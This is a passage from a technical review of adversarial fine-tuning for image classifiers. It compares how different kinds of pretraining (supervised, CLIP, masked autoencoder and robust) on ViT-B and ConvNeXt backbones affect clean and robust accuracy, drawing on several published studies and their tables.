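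The last row is a reason for caution because the same backbone scored 50.8% with one loss and 19.4% with the other. The lower score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a property of the backbone's features, and DINO's low scores could have a similar cause.

Whether CLIP is a good starting point for a ViT-B also depends on the loss. With classic adversarial training, CLIP trails the supervised ImageNet-1k model by 9 points, in line with what Hua and colleagues found for CLIP. With TRADES, it leads by 1 point. TRADES includes a label loss on clean images, so the head can learn the task while the backbone is still vulnerable to attacks. This may help for the same reason that starting with a small perturbation budget does. However, the KL penalty has a weight of only 1, so much of the advantage from TRADES may come from clean and corrupted images, and the totals don't separate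 this from better robustness.

ConvNeXt-B gave more consistent results with full fine-tuning.

| ConvNeXt-B pretraining | TRADES | Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 64.7 | 51.4 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12k and ImageNet-1k labels | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| Robust, ImageNet-1k | 55.4 | 45.9 |

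Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raised the average by 11 points with TRADES and 5 with classic training. The same change lowered ViT-B's average by 11 and 9 points, respectively. More labelled data therefore doesn't reliably help, at least with searches this short. Further training on labels after CLIP also had mixed effects with TRADES, raising ViT-B's average by 8 points and lowering ConvNeXt-B's by 16.

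Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k and CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B differ by less than two points on ConvNeXt-B with either loss. But the CLIP pretraining used far more images, so this doesn't show that the two objectives are equally good. The benchmark has no pair of backbones pretrained on the same images, one with labels and the other with text.

Architecture has the clearest effect. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B share five kinds of pretraining in the benchmark, including the robust one. With two losses for each, ConvNeXt-B scores at least 10 points higher than ViT-B in all ten comparisons. The pretraining recipes also differ in other ways, so convolution may not be the whole reason. Models that use attention can also do well. Swin-B, a transformer with supervised pretraining, averaged 60.2% with TRADES. EVA-02, whose pretraining reconstructs the features of a CLIP encoder instead of pixels,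 reached 58.7%.

The benchmark applies the same recipe to models pretrained with supervised learning, the original DINO, MAE and CLIP, but omits DINOv2, DINO's more widely used successor. Khodabandeh and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned DINOv2 with FARE and LORE, but their loss and test differed too much from the benchmark's to place DINOv2 in this ranking.

### Frozen backbones and short training

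The masked autoencoder is the clearest case of a backbone that needs full fine-tuning. With TRADES, its average was 2.9% with a linear probe and 36.4% after full fine-tuning. Its features evidently contain useful information that a linear head can't extract. Heuillet and colleagues recommend linear probing with TRADES to predict, with little compute, which backbones will do well after full fine-tuning. It was the better of their two low-compute tests overall, but a developer who relied on it would have rejected the masked autoencoder.

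For linear probing, they also conclude that robust pretraining is best, since robust backbones took the top eight places. The ranking uses the Borda score, which rewards a model for each other model it outperforms on each dataset and kind of image, however small the margin. An EfficientNet ranked tenth with an average accuracy of 1.8%, which is what guessing would give on these six datasets. A classifier that always gives the same answer is equally accurate on clean and attacked images, so it can outrank a useful classifier whose accuracy drops to zero under attack.

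A robust DeiT-S (a small transformer) still has the highest average accuracy, at 30.4%, but standard backbones follow closely, with EVA-02 at 27.0%, Swin-B at 26.7% and CLIP's ConvNeXt-B at 25.1%. A model with no resistance to attack could still average 27% if it scored about 68% on clean and corrupted images and zero under all three attacks. That would fit with Hua and colleagues' finding that probes on standard backbones have almost no robustness. Someone who needs only clean accuracy might choose one of these standard backbones, but would then have no reason to train the probe on attacked images.

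Five epochs of full fine-tuning were too few for standard backbones. The ConvNeXt-B that led after 50 epochs averaged 19.3% after five, while the best five-epoch model, a smaller ConvNeXt with robust pretraining, reached 25.8%.

### Clean and robust accuracy separately

Ngnawé and colleagues used several of the same backbones and published both clean and robust accuracy. With their gradual schedule, whether supervised or CLIP pretraining works better depends on the task. The table compares two ViT-B models at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under APGD.

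| Dataset | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | CLIP, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 58.6 / 13.2 | 69.8 / 33.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 73.4 / 19.1 | 86.7 / 58.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 73.4 / 23.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 74.8 / 46.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | 70.7 / 15.7 | 63.2 / 20.9 |

CLIP gives higher robust accuracy than supervised ImageNet pretraining on all five datasets. Its clean accuracy is more than 10 points higher on aircraft and cars but lower on Caltech-256 and dogs. On dogs, supervised pretraining again benefits because ImageNet includes the breeds.

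The ConvNeXt models show much the same pattern, except that supervised pretraining also gives 6 points higher clean accuracy on birds. On dogs, its lead is 8 points. The supervised model is also slightly more robust on both datasets, perhaps because it was pretrained on ImageNet-22k. For clean accuracy, it helps to check which pretraining data covered the distinctions that the new task requires.

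The two groups got different results for CLIP's ConvNeXt with a fixed budget. In the benchmark, it averaged 51.4% with classic adversarial training, slightly above the 50.4% of the supervised ConvNeXt that Ngnawé and colleagues used. In Ngnawé and colleagues' fixed-budget runs, CLIP's ConvNeXt scored only about 3% on clean images of both aircraft and cars. With scores that low in the benchmark, it would have needed about 76% on average across the other four datasets, attacks included, to reach 51.4%. The benchmark's search was longer and allowed separate learning rates for the backbone and the head, so better settings probably prevented the failure. A poor result for CLIP under one recipe is therefore weak evidence against its features.

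### Pretraining without extra images

Most of these backbones were pretrained on far more images than they were fine-tuned on. Two older studies used the same images for both stages, so their results show whether standard pretraining helps even when it adds no data.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 without its labels, using three tasks: choosing the patch that fits a gap, predicting how far an image had been rotated, and working out the order of shuffled patches. They pretrained on each task with and without attacks, then fine-tuned on the labels. The table averages results over the three tasks, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the test attack.

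| Pretraining | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Epochs of adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72 | 47.22 | 99 |
| Standard | 85.80 | 50.77 | 50 |
| Robust | 85.39 | 50.35 | 48 |

Adversarial fine-tuning supplied nearly all of the robustness. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on clean images instead, robust accuracy was 0% even after robust pretraining. They describe robust pretraining mainly as a way to speed up adversarial fine-tuning, but in their results standard pretraining helped almost as much. It also halved the number of epochs, and its average clean and robust accuracies were slightly higher. Robust pretraining mattered more when the pretrained layers stayed frozen. Adversarially training only the remaining layers then gave 32.6% to 45.1% robust accuracy.

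Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran a similar test at a larger scale in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs at 4/255, starting either from random weights or from a standard classifier trained on the same dataset. "Stem" marks versions in which a few small convolutions replace the layer that cuts the image into patches. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

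| Architecture | Random start | Standard start |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 |
| ViT-S with stem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 |

Starting adversarial training from a standard-trained classifier instead of random weights improves accuracy for every architecture, by an average of 6.5 points on clean images and 7.0 under attack. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low clean loss, which they say helps in the first stages of adversarial training. However, the models that started from a classifier had more training in total, counting the epochs used to train that classifier, so part of the gain might disappear if the randomly initialized models trained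 for longer.

Standard pretraining also makes it possible to train with heavy data augmentation, which mixes images together and erases parts of them. This augmentation made ConvNeXt training fail from random weights. When training started from standard pretrained weights, it raised ConvNeXt-T to 71.0% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy. Extending training to 300 epochs raised these to 72.4% and 48.6%.

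Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy considerably. The three small networks with stems scored between 79.2% and 80.9% as standard classifiers, and between 69.1% and 71.2% after 50 epochs of adversarial training without heavy augmentation.

Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with ImageNet-21k pretraining, even though pretraining data on that scale helped ConvNeXt-B by 5 to 11 points in the 2025 benchmark. The amount of fine-tuning data may explain the difference. Adversarial training on ImageNet-1k uses 1.28 million images, which is enough to learn most of the features the task needs. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand photographs of cars or flowers depends much more on its pretraining.
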